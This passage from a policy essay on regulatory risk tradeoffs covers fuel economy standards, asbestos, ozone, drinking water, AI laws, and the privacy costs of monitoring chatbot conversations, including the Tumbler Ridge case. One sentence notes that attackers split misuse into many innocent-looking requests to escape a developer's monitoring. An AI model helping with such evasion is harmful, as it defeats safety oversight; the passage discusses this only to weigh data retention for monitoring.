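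In 1989 the economist Robert Crandall and John Graham, who later wrote *Risk versus Risk* with Wiener, published an estimate that the standards had made 1989 cars about 500 pounds lighter than they would otherwise have been. They calculated that this would cause 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths over ten years. By then General Motors and Ford had pressed for lower standards, and NHTSA had granted several.

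### The court that asked for candour

NHTSA lowered the fuel economy standard to 26.5 mpg for 1989 but refused to lower it for 1990. A consumer organisation and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, sued. ELR's case summary, *Competitive Enter. Inst. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Admin* (1992), reports that they argued the 27.5 mpg standard pushed buyers into smaller, less safe cars. The agency essentially argued that makers could meet the standard without shrinking their cars, so it did not really reduce safety.

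The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the agency in *Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1992). Judge Stephen Williams opened the opinion with "Choice means giving something up." The agency had evidence that large cars were safer and that its fuel-economy standard made them harder to buy. It had to compare cars under that standard with cars under a looser one, which might have become heavier even if cars had stopped getting lighter. The court left NHTSA free to accept more deaths in order to save oil, but objected that the agency had done so while denying that there was a trade-off.

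Chief Judge Abner Mikva dissented on this point in *Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* because he thought the majority had intruded on the agency's domain. His worry was reasonable, since a judge who sends back every disputed forecast can stop an agency from doing anything. But the majority asked only for an honest explanation, a modest demand on an agency whose main job is safety.

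The victory changed no cars, and NHTSA kept the 27.5 mpg figure for 1990, a model year that had long since ended, after giving a fuller explanation. A different panel of judges upheld the decision in 1995. *CEIs CAFE Litigation* (2011), an account by the losing side, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, stresses that those judges also found the agency's treatment of safety troubling. The standard did not change in the meantime, and from 1996 to 2001 Congress used annual budget laws to stop the agency from changing the standards at all, which also stopped it from correcting their design.

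### How many people had died?

In 2002 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, published the best-known estimate. It concluded that the lighter and smaller cars of the late 1970s and early 1980s had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths in 1993, or roughly 3 to 6 percent of the about 40,000 deaths on American roads that year. The committee drew on NHTSA research that related weight to death rates in crashes.

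Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, dissented. They thought the evidence much less certain than the majority did, because small-car buyers also differ from other buyers in age, driving habits and where they drive. They also argued that cutting the weight of all vehicles by the same proportion might cause few or no extra deaths. In the head-on example, for instance, the changes in speed would still be 20 and 40 if both cars lost a tenth of their weight.

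The estimate also covers more than the effect of the standards, because petrol was expensive in the late 1970s and makers would have built some smaller cars without a law. Attributing all the deaths and fuel savings to the regulation therefore overstates both its harm and its benefit.

Later research supports part of the dissent. NHTSA's 2025 proposal to relax the standards, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III*, relies on a 2016 study by Puckett and Kindelberger. They found that making the heaviest vehicles lighter probably reduces total deaths, while making the lightest vehicles lighter probably increases deaths among occupants and slightly helps pedestrians and cyclists. None of the proposal's estimates for weight reaches the usual 95 percent level of statistical confidence, though several reach 85 percent. NHTSA uses them as the best available, which seems right,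 but they are too uncertain to support a confident count of deaths.

### Standards based on size

The committee's majority and its critics could agree that the standards should not reward smaller cars. NHTSA introduced size-based standards for light trucks starting with the 2008 model year, at first as an option. In 2007, Congress required standards of this general type for cars too, and cars moved to them in 2011. Graham lists higher fuel efficiency for cars and trucks among the lifesaving work of his White House office.

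The size in question is the *footprint*, the area of the rectangle between the four wheels. In the middle range of sizes, the formula sets a target for fuel use:

Gallons per mile = *c* × footprint + *d*

The regulator chooses the slope *c* and the constant *d*, along with an upper and a lower limit on the target. With an invented but realistic slope of 0.0005 and constant of 0.004, a car with a footprint of 52 square feet may use 0.030 gallons per mile, or about 33 mpg. If the maker shrinks it to 42 square feet, the allowance falls to 0.025 gallons per mile, or 40 mpg. The smaller car uses less fuel but has to meet a stricter target, so the maker gains much less by shrinking it. If the maker replaces steel with aluminium and keeps the car the same size, the target stays the same and all the fuel saved counts toward meeting it.

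Basing the standards on vehicle size was close to a risk-superior move, because the standards could rise without pushing people into smaller cars. NHTSA's 2025 proposal acknowledges that the change had "some positive effect". But the change also created a loophole, since a maker can get an easier target by making a car larger. The older division between cars and light trucks also remained. According to the proposal, that division had led makers to replace most station wagons with minivans and crossovers, which count as trucks and face looser standards.

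The correction took more than thirty years from the first standards in 1978, much longer than the one for airbags. One reason was that nobody could prove from a wrecked small car that its driver would have bought a bigger one under a different law. The harm showed up only in statistical comparisons, which both camps could keep disputing. The energy benefit was easier to measure. The agency that had to count the deaths was also defending the standards that might have caused them.

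### From lighter cars to dearer cars

Once fuel-economy standards were based on vehicle size, opponents of strict standards turned to a different argument, that fuel-saving technology makes new cars more expensive, so people keep older, more dangerous cars longer. The first Trump administration used this argument in 2018 when it proposed freezing the standards, which it predicted would prevent about 12,700 deaths. EPA engineers objected that, with errors in the administration's model corrected, the freeze would slightly increase deaths. The final rule in 2020 let the standards rise slowly, and the administration's estimate of deaths prevented had fallen to about 3,300.

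Under President Biden, NHTSA raised fuel economy standards in 2022 by 8 percent a year for 2024 and 2025 and 10 percent for 2026. A later rule added 2 percent a year and aimed at an average of 50.4 mpg in 2031. On 28 September 2026 the second Trump administration cut that figure to 34.9 mpg, with annual increases of at most 1 percent, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). In *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize "Freedom Means Affordable Cars" Initiative*, the US Department of Transportation promises that new cars will cost $1,300 less on average and that higher sales of new cars will save 1,900 lives and prevent more than 300,000 serious injuries.

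The 2025 proposal explains where such numbers come from. NHTSA's model has three routes from weaker standards to fewer deaths:

- Makers have less reason to cut weight.
- Cheaper new cars replace old ones sooner.
- People drive less, because each mile costs more in fuel.

The third is an odd thing to present as a safety benefit. NHTSA treats drivers as having accepted 90 percent of the risk of extra trips in exchange for the benefit of travelling, so most of these deaths don't affect its estimate of net benefits, though they can still appear in a count of lives.

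The second route has a real but small effect in any one year. The agency assumes that a 5 percent rise in price cuts sales by 2 percent. A $1,300 price cut on a $50,000 car is 2.6 percent, so sales would rise by about 1 percent. The modeled effect is smaller, because the agency also assumes that buyers consider three years of fuel costs, which weaker standards increase. Experts cited in *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules* (St. John, 2026) say looser standards do not necessarily make cars cheaper.

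The safety gain can be compared with the cost of the extra fuel. In the proposal, NHTSA values a death at $14.1 million, which includes the *value of a statistical life* (the sum people will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided) and costs such as medical care. It values an average nonfatal injury at $338,000. At those values, the 1,900 lives are worth about $27 billion and the 300,000 injuries about $101 billion, or more if the injuries are worse than average. NHTSA also expects drivers to burn over 121 billion more gallons of fuel through 2050, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026), a statement from one of the groups suing. At $3 a gallon, that fuel would cost $363 billion, not counting any harm from pollution. The two totals may not cover the same years, and neither gives less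 weight to later effects. But they suggest that the safety gain cannot justify the rule without the savings on car prices. The same group says that, on the administration's projections, buyers will spend over $1,600 more on fuel over a car's life, more than the $1,300 they save.

The price argument also applies well beyond fuel economy, because any rule that makes new cars more expensive, including the airbag requirement, keeps some old ones on the road. An administration that counts this effect only against rules it dislikes is doing what Rascoff and Revesz criticized, but supporters of strict standards should count it too.

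It is also unclear how much the change will affect what makers build. Congress cut the fines for missing the standards to zero in 2025, and experts quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* say the new standards therefore seem inconsequential. The EPA had already repealed its own greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in February 2026 (*Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). If makers could have ignored the stricter standard without being fined, weakening it saves fewer lives than the government expects and wastes less fuel than opponents fear.

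Environmental and consumer groups sued on 2 October 2026, and New Jersey joined the court fight (Knapp, *New Jersey joins court fight over federal fuel economy standards*, 2026). The groups argue that the law requires the "maximum feasible" standard (Center for Biological Diversity, *Trump Administration Guts Mile-Per-Gallon Auto Rule*, 2026). Critics now have reason to ask whether the agency has exaggerated the harm to safety to weaken the standard. In 1992, its critics accused it of hiding such harm to keep a fuel standard.

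## When must a regulator count the harm its own rule causes?

NHTSA accepted that safety was relevant to its fuel economy standards, so the judges in 1992 only had to decide whether it had been candid about the deaths. In other disputes, the parties disagree about whether the agency may consider a side effect at all. The answer depends mostly on the wording of the statute, which varies among American safety laws. The Congressional Research Service (2011) named this variation as one of the obstacles to trading off risks between programmes.

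### Asbestos and its substitutes

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists fire. Workers who breathe its dust can develop lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the tissue around the lungs, often decades later. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos. It relied on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let it act against an "unreasonable risk", but only with the "least burdensome" measures that gave adequate protection. The agency expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave later deaths less weight, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

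Manufacturers challenged EPA's asbestos rule and won most of their case in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, objected that EPA had refused to estimate the harm from products that would replace asbestos and had not evaluated milder measures.

Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths EPA expected to prevent. Most new vehicles already had asbestos-free brakes, and the judges thought a ban on asbestos brakes in new vehicles seemed reasonable. But older cars had brake systems designed for asbestos linings, and a study EPA had commissioned left it unclear whether substitutes would be safe in them. EPA replied that NHTSA would soon regulate the new linings, but the judges answered that the problem might be technical rather than regulatory, and that EPA had to consider whether extra crashes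 would outweigh the cancers the ban prevented.

EPA expected its ban on asbestos-cement pipe to save about three lives in thirteen years. Buyers would have switched to iron or PVC pipe, and EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might carry a similar cancer risk. The judges added that PVC plants might be killing up to 20 people a year. That comparison was unfair to EPA because the figure covered PVC plants as a whole, and the ban would have added only the deaths from making extra pipe. But EPA had never estimated those deaths, so it had no better number to offer.

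The judges wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or a substitute causes it. They required EPA to consider a substitute's dangers once somebody produced credible evidence of them, but not to find and test every substitute.

To meet the objection about milder measures, EPA would have had to do much more. It had compared only two options, the existing rules and a total ban. The judges wanted it to start with the mildest measure, such as a warning label, and work out the costs and benefits of each stricter one before it reached a ban. They also thought parts of the ban absurdly expensive. Banning asbestos shingles, for example, would cost $72 million to $106 million for each life saved. These figures were too high because EPA had counted only the deaths the ban would prevent in the first thirteen years. The judges rightly blamed EPA for choosing such a short period, but they still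 used the figures against it.

EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the old law, Rothschild (2024) writes in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*. In 2016 Congress deleted the words "least burdensome", so EPA no longer has to work through milder measures step by step before choosing a ban. EPA now first determines whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, without considering cost. It did this in May 2026 for 1,2-dichloroethane, which is used to make vinyl chloride, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). EPA must consider costs when it then chooses a restriction. Before it bans a use, it must also consider whether a safer and affordable substitute will be available, as the judges had demanded.

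The new law led to EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), which bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The ban could have disrupted the supply of chlorine, which waterworks need to kill germs, because eight factories used asbestos to make it. State drinking-water officials raised this problem with EPA, according to *EPA Finalizes Asbestos Ban* (2024), a notice from their association, ASDWA. EPA stopped the factories' asbestos imports at once but gave them years to convert, with six of the eight due to finish within five years. As a result, workers will be exposed to some asbestos for longer, but the supply of chlorine will be steadier.

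EPA's asbestos ban stands, but no court has judged whether the agency properly weighed the ban's side effects. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, decided on 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge, including those from campaigners who wanted a wider ban. No challenger had proved *standing*, meaning a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. According to Gelman's *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026), this is the first asbestos ban under this law to survive an appeal.

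Two months earlier, other judges of the same court had overturned EPA's restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride. Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* that they found errors of law and too little evidence. According to Jones (2026) in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, the judges required EPA to show an unreasonable risk for each use it restricts and read the phrase "to the extent necessary" as a limit on broad bans. If other judges follow that reading, EPA may again have to explain why milder measures would not be enough, even though Congress deleted the words that once required this explanation.

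### Ozone and sunlight

Ground-level ozone damages the lungs, but it also blocks a little ultraviolet light. When EPA tightened its limit on the pollutant in 1997, opponents argued that cleaner air would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. EPA replied that the Clean Air Act let it consider only the harm a pollutant does.

The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that reading in *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999). The Act required EPA to base its limits on "all identifiable effects" of a pollutant in the air, and the judges thought it bizarre that a health law would make the agency consider only the harmful ones.

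EPA now had to weigh the loss of ozone's protection against sunlight, but it did not have to change the limit. In January 2003 it concluded that the evidence was too uncertain to justify a weaker limit. Ground-level ozone is only a small part of the ozone that sunlight passes through. The limit mainly reduces peaks on the worst days in particular places, whereas skin cancer depends on years of exposure and on how much time people spend outdoors. Critics who forecast thousands of extra skin cancers a year had assumed much the same drop in ozone everywhere. EPA kept the limit, then tightened it in 2008 and 2015.

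Nearly four years of extra work therefore left the limit unchanged. That was a poor result for the opponents if they wanted a different rule, but EPA, which had refused to consider the harm, now gave reasons that other scientists could check.

The industry also wanted EPA to count the cost of meeting the limit, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Congress had told EPA to set limits "requisite to protect the public health", with a margin of safety, and mentioned cost elsewhere in the Act but not there. The industry argued that cost affects health too, since closing factories makes people poorer and poverty makes them ill. Justice Antonin Scalia called this "unquestionably true", but reasoned that Congress had also known it and would have mentioned cost if it had wanted EPA to weigh it. States may still consider cost when deciding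 how to meet the limits.

EPA must count the skin cancers that cleaner air might cause, but not the illnesses that lost jobs might cause. This distinction would matter little to the people who became ill, but it is useful because any costly rule can make people poorer. Graham and Wiener left that effect out of their method for this reason.

Justice Stephen Breyer argued in a separate opinion that EPA could consider whether a limit would do more harm to health than good, because a limit that did more harm than good would not protect the public. Rascoff and Revesz called this opinion path-breaking for risk tradeoff analysis, but it doesn't bind lower courts because no other justice joined it.

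Many economists dislike laws that bar regulators from considering cost. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, blames restrictive mandates from Congress for rules that cost an excessive amount per life saved. The asbestos ban fits this explanation poorly, because EPA approved its most expensive parts under a law that required it to consider cost.

### Drinking water

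Chlorine kills the bacteria that cause typhoid and cholera. It also reacts with rotting plant matter in river water to form by-products such as chloroform, which may cause cancer. Waterworks can reduce the by-products by disinfecting less, but then more germs survive. In 1993 a parasite called *Cryptosporidium*, which chlorine barely harms, got through a treatment plant in Milwaukee and made about 400,000 people ill.

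Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA normally sets each limit as close as feasible to the level at which a contaminant harms nobody. Since 1996, the Act has let EPA set a different limit, one that minimises the overall risk to health, if the treatment needed to reach the strictest feasible limit would raise the level of another contaminant or interfere with its treatment. EPA must also publish an analysis that covers any new risk from compliance and any ancillary reduction in other contaminants. It may not count reductions that another rule already requires, and Wiener attached the same condition to ancillary benefits.

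EPA may loosen many drinking-water limits when their benefits don't justify their costs, but Congress barred it from doing so for disinfectants, their by-products and *Cryptosporidium*. EPA can loosen a by-product limit because of the risk of infection, but not because of the cost to water companies.

In December 1998 EPA issued two linked rules. One cut the limit for trihalomethanes, the by-products that include chloroform, from 100 to 80 micrograms per litre. The other required larger waterworks with high levels of by-products to measure how well their disinfection killed germs, and to consult state officials before making significant changes to it. These waterworks could then no longer meet the first rule by killing fewer germs without the state's knowledge. In 2006 EPA considered halving the limit on bromate, a by-product of disinfecting water with ozone. It decided against this because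 waterworks might have given up ozone, which kills *Cryptosporidium* far better than chlorine does.

EPA had an easier task with drinking water than with asbestos brakes. It regulated both risks itself. The same people also drink the disinfection by-products and the germs, so nobody had to decide whether one group should bear a risk to protect another.

### Proportionality and gross disproportion

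EU judges require every EU measure to be *proportionate*, which means that it is suitable for its aim, that no less onerous measure would achieve the aim equally well, and that its disadvantages are not out of proportion to the aim. A side effect can matter in each part of this test. But when legislators have made a complex policy choice, the Court of Justice overturns the measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

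The Court's 2018 ruling on snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, shows how much room this leaves. The EU bans the sale of snus in every member state except Sweden. The manufacturer Swedish Match argued that the ban damaged health because snus is less harmful than cigarettes and could help smokers quit. The Court upheld the ban, partly because legislators could reasonably fear that snus would attract young people to nicotine. Critics of the ban point out that Sweden has the lowest smoking rate in the EU, though that alone doesn't prove that snus is the reason. The Court required only that the legislators' choice not be plainly wrong, whereas the American judges in the asbestos case made the agency estimate the harm from substitutes.

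British law makes whoever creates a risk responsible for weighing it against the burden of preventing it. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The accepted meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road gave way. The Board argued that shoring up all its roads would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Board had not shown this, so the miner's widow won.

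In practice, the standard multiplies the benefit of a precaution before comparing it with the cost. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, Britain's safety regulator suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers and ten for high risks to the public. If a precaution would prevent 0.1 expected deaths among workers, and preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require the precaution if it cost less than that, but with a factor of three the employer must pay up to £600,000.

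Asquith's formula has no obvious place for injuries that a precaution causes to others. If they counted as part of the employer's sacrifice, the multiplier would apply to them, and at a factor of three the employer would have to take a precaution that killed two people to save one. The sensible course is to subtract the risk the precaution creates from its benefit first, and then apply the multiplier only to money, time and trouble.

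### What the AI laws require

The EU AI Act has no general duty to weigh side effects, but several of its articles require some form of weighing.

| Decision under the AI Act | Who decides | What they must consider |
|---|---|---|
| Police use of live facial recognition in public | Police and the authority that approves the use | The harm if the system stays off, and the effects on the rights of everyone concerned |
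| Adding a use to the high-risk list | European Commission | The harms of that use and its benefits to individuals and society |
| Choosing safety measures for a high-risk system | Provider | How the Act's requirements affect one another in combination |
| Letting a high-risk system onto the market before its normal check | National authority | Exceptional reasons, such as protecting life, health or key infrastructure |
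| Setting a fine | National authority | The gravity of the breach, and whether a small company could survive the fine |

The facial recognition article comes closest to risk-risk tradeoff analysis. Police must consider the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm from using the technology and from not using it, the same three quantities that the formula for net gain multiplies.

The Act gives the Commission no such list for general-purpose models and does not require it to estimate users' losses before having a model withdrawn, but the principle of proportionality still applies. Suppose the Commission had a model withdrawn because criminals used it to break into computers, while hospitals used it to find and repair their own security flaws. The company could argue in court that a better filter would have given the same protection and that the withdrawal left hospitals exposed. The judges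 would have to consider both arguments, but they would probably allow the Commission wide discretion on technical questions.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act hardly address side effects, partly because they do little that could cause large ones. Neither requires an official to approve a release. SB 53 lets California's Attorney General seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation and does not require the office to weigh side effects first. It does address the risk that a published safety framework could help an attacker, by letting developers redact passages to protect cybersecurity or public safety.

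The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". American judges have long understood "unreasonable risk" to require comparing the danger with the harm that the regulation itself does, and the Fifth Circuit relied on that understanding in 1991. The amended act dropped the ban, so it does not require that comparison.

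The Senate draft that would let federal officials block unsafe models could raise the question again. If Congress passed such a law without mentioning side effects, judges would probably still require the agency to consider the serious ones. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court considered limits on mercury from power stations, which EPA could impose only if they were "appropriate and necessary". EPA had decided that cost was irrelevant to that question. Scalia, writing for a majority of five, disagreed. He counted damage to health as a kind of cost and wrote that no regulation is appropriate if it does "significantly more harm than good". A word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" in an AI law would therefore require the agency to consider side effects. Wording like that of the Clean Air Act would stop the agency from considering money, but probably not harm to health. Some laws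 exclude even harm to health. In antitrust cases, for example, judges refuse to weigh safety.

Bull and Ellig (2019) sort American statutes by whether they require agencies to consider benefits or costs, and federal appeals courts have examined an agency's economic analysis much more closely where Congress listed the factors to consider. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret statutes without deferring to the agency. The federal appeals court in Washington did so in August 2026 when it upheld EPA's decision to list two long-lasting industrial chemicals as hazardous (Beveridge & Diamond, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*), but it accepted the agency's technical estimates of cleanup costs (Williams Mullen, *EPA’s PFAS Hazardous Substance Designation Survives Challenge*). An AI regulator could likewise expect judges to decide for themselves whether the statute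 requires it to count a side effect, but mostly to accept its estimate of the effect's size.

State regulators can also lose in court for weighing concerns that the legislature did not tell them to consider. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a smoking ban by state health officials, partly because it included economic and social exemptions that the officials had written without guidance from the legislature. New York's AI office could face the same objection if it softened a rule to protect competition or innovation without wording in the RAISE Act that allowed this.

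Someone must also be able to sue over the side effect. Car buyers who wanted larger vehicles were able to in the fuel economy litigation. The chemical associations failed in November 2026, even though the asbestos ban applied directly to their industry, after filing an opening brief that identified none of their members and described no injury. An AI company that had to withdraw a model could easily prove its loss. A patient diagnosed late because the hospital no longer had the model would have a much harder time tracing the delay to the regulator's order.

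## Does overseeing AI mean collecting more personal data?

Some oversight needs no personal data. A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with explosives without reading anyone's messages. Checking how a system treated particular people, or what particular people did with it, does involve personal data.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act, so privacy has firmer legal protection than most other things an AI rule might harm. The European Union's 2026 amendments confirm that the Act does not override the GDPR, apart from special rules for bias testing and some supervised trials.

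### Logs

From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, and organisations that use them, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR sets no fixed period, but it lets an organisation keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of processing it requires.

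The two rules are compatible for the first six months, because the Act supplies the purpose for keeping logs. After that, the organisation has to justify keeping them itself, and some harms take longer to appear. If an emergency caller dies waiting, investigators will want the log within days, but a tumour that an AI system missed on a scan may take two years to show. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months cannot explain the error, but keeping them all for years means holding data on thousands of healthy patients to explain errors that affected a few.

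A log's contents matter as much as how long it is kept. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition cameras, the Act requires logs to record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the images that led to a match, and who checked the result. The log can leave out passers-by who matched nobody, but then an investigator can't use it to find a wanted person the system failed to recognise.

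Other people may also want stored records for their own purposes. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* wanted evidence for a copyright case. The order covered users who had no part in the case, and it included some conversations that they had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new conversations lasted until September.

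A narrower duty to retain data does less damage to privacy. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* proposes that California require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. That is ten times the European minimum for logs, but the requirement would cover far fewer people.

### Sensitive data for bias testing

Bias tests can need a lot of data. To distinguish a wrong-refusal rate of 10 percent from 15 percent with the usual statistical confidence, a tester needs about 700 reliable applicants from each group. If a minority makes up 2 percent of a lender's reliable applicants, the lender has to record the ethnicity of about 35,000 of them to find enough.

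The AI Act permits the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The tester must replace names with codes, restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why it was necessary.

*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the wider permission in principle while it was still a proposal. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They acknowledged that testing with sensitive data creates a risk for the people whose data is used, but argued that undetected bias may create a wider risk for everyone the system later judges. They did not quantify either risk.

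They also asked for limits, and the final law contains several. The European Commission had proposed to allow the processing where it was "necessary", but the legislators restored the older standard of "strictly necessary". They also added tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example outside the high-risk list, and made clear that the wider permission creates no duty to test.

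The digital rights network EDRi still objects, and its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendments weaken or complicate safeguards. Its concern about scale is reasonable, because many more organisations may now hold such data, and the safeguards only work if somebody enforces them. An organisation that suspects its system of discriminating can also choose not to test it.

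Two of the conditions protect privacy but weaken safety somewhat. If no other party is allowed access to the data, an outside auditor may have to rely on the company's own results. A company that has deleted the data has to collect it again to test the next version of the system for bias.

### Scanning conversations for misuse

Developers monitor users mostly with software. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's systems analyse what users write and do, and flag conversations for trained staff to read in context. OpenAI also says that some dangers become visible only over a long conversation, or over several. To see a pattern across conversations, a developer has to keep old ones and know which belong to the same person.

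Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 sets how long companies keep users' conversations, so companies mostly decide this in their own terms, within the GDPR's limits in Europe. Under the terms Anthropic introduced in autumn 2025, it keeps consumers' conversations for up to five years if they let it train models on them, and for about 30 days otherwise. It may keep conversations that break its rules for up to two years, and the scores its safety software gave them for up to seven. OpenAI's standard retention period for business customers who connected their own software to its models was also 30 days at the time.

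Both companies also offered some businesses *zero-retention* contracts, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. Even these contracts had exceptions. Anthropic kept the results of its safety checks, for example, and OpenAI could keep images that appeared to show child abuse.

Zero-retention contracts are riskiest for the most capable models. A hacker can split an attack into dozens of requests that each look innocent, and a developer that stores none of them will struggle to see that they are connected. If developers refused zero retention for their strongest models, they would catch more of these attacks. But a law firm or hospital that isn't allowed to leave confidential information with a supplier would then have to use a weaker model or none.

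### When should a developer call the police?

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

Ann O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Software had detected the account, but the staff who reviewed it found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would now report the same account. She did not give a date for the change, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for one. The company found a second account only after the shooter's name became public.

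When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might pass some to the police, Noor Al-Sibai reported in *Futurism* that users were furious at the intrusion. After the shooting, Canadian ministers were angry that the company had not passed on enough. Solomon asked it to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*), which it could do only for messages it had kept.

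British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI's published policy is to give governments user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens life. This rule is sound for living users, but here it also kept evidence from a government that was suing the company.

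The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposed a legal duty to report users. He feared that a low threshold would expose innocent people to police investigations and that the duty would spread to email and stored documents. He wanted companies to publish their reporting thresholds and the number of people they report each year.

Canada's government chose a middle course in Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission, which would have to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the federal police. According to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, the commission would have to take privacy into account, and the bill would not oblige companies to search for harmful content. But the bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties and not conversations with a chatbot, which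 many people treat as just as private. Chatbot companies would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*, which meets part of Geist's demand.

| Standard | What triggers a report to the police |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's public statement, 2025 | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others |
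| OpenAI's decision on the shooter's account, June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning |
| OpenAI's current criteria | An imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not mentioned a target, means or time |
| Guidelines under Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person |

The last standard is by far the lowest because it requires neither imminence nor a plan. The guidelines would be advisory, but an opinion piece in the *Epoch Times* argues that companies facing vague duties and fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue will monitor and report more anyway. The bill doesn't require them to, but it does give them an incentive.

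Another part of the bill could protect people without informing the police. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a chatbot service would have to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. Software has to check every conversation for this, but the service doesn't have to store the result. The interruption will help people who want to be stopped, but probably few others.

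The bill is now before a House of Commons committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). The responsible minister testified in late November (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Much of the argument concerns a different part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

### Why most alarms are false

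Lowering the threshold for flagging users catches more dangerous people, but when such people are very rare, it also flags far more harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack. The company's software flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users. About 10,000 of the roughly 10,090 people flagged are therefore harmless.

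Staff now read the conversations of all 10,090 people. If they recognise 80 percent of the attackers and clear 95 percent of the harmless people, the police receive 572 names, of which 72, or about one in eight, belong to attackers. If the company then lowers its threshold so that staff pass on 90 percent of the attackers but clear only 80 percent of the harmless people, the police receive the names of 81 attackers and 2,000 harmless people, an increase of nine attackers and 1,500 harmless people.

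Lowering the threshold could still be worthwhile. If the police managed to stop a third of the attackers they heard about, it would prevent three attacks, with 500 pointless investigations for each. Many people would accept that to prevent another Tumbler Ridge, as long as the investigations did little harm. But some do great harm. In 2020, a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old woman, during a wellness check.

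Fear of being reported may also stop people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, which would prevent the chatbot from directing them to help. The balance of benefit and harm depends on how often this would happen, which nobody knows, as well as on the error rates.

### What happened when banks had to report their customers

Banks have had a similar duty for decades. An American bank must file a report when it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime, and it may not tell the customer. In the 2023 fiscal year, American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports.

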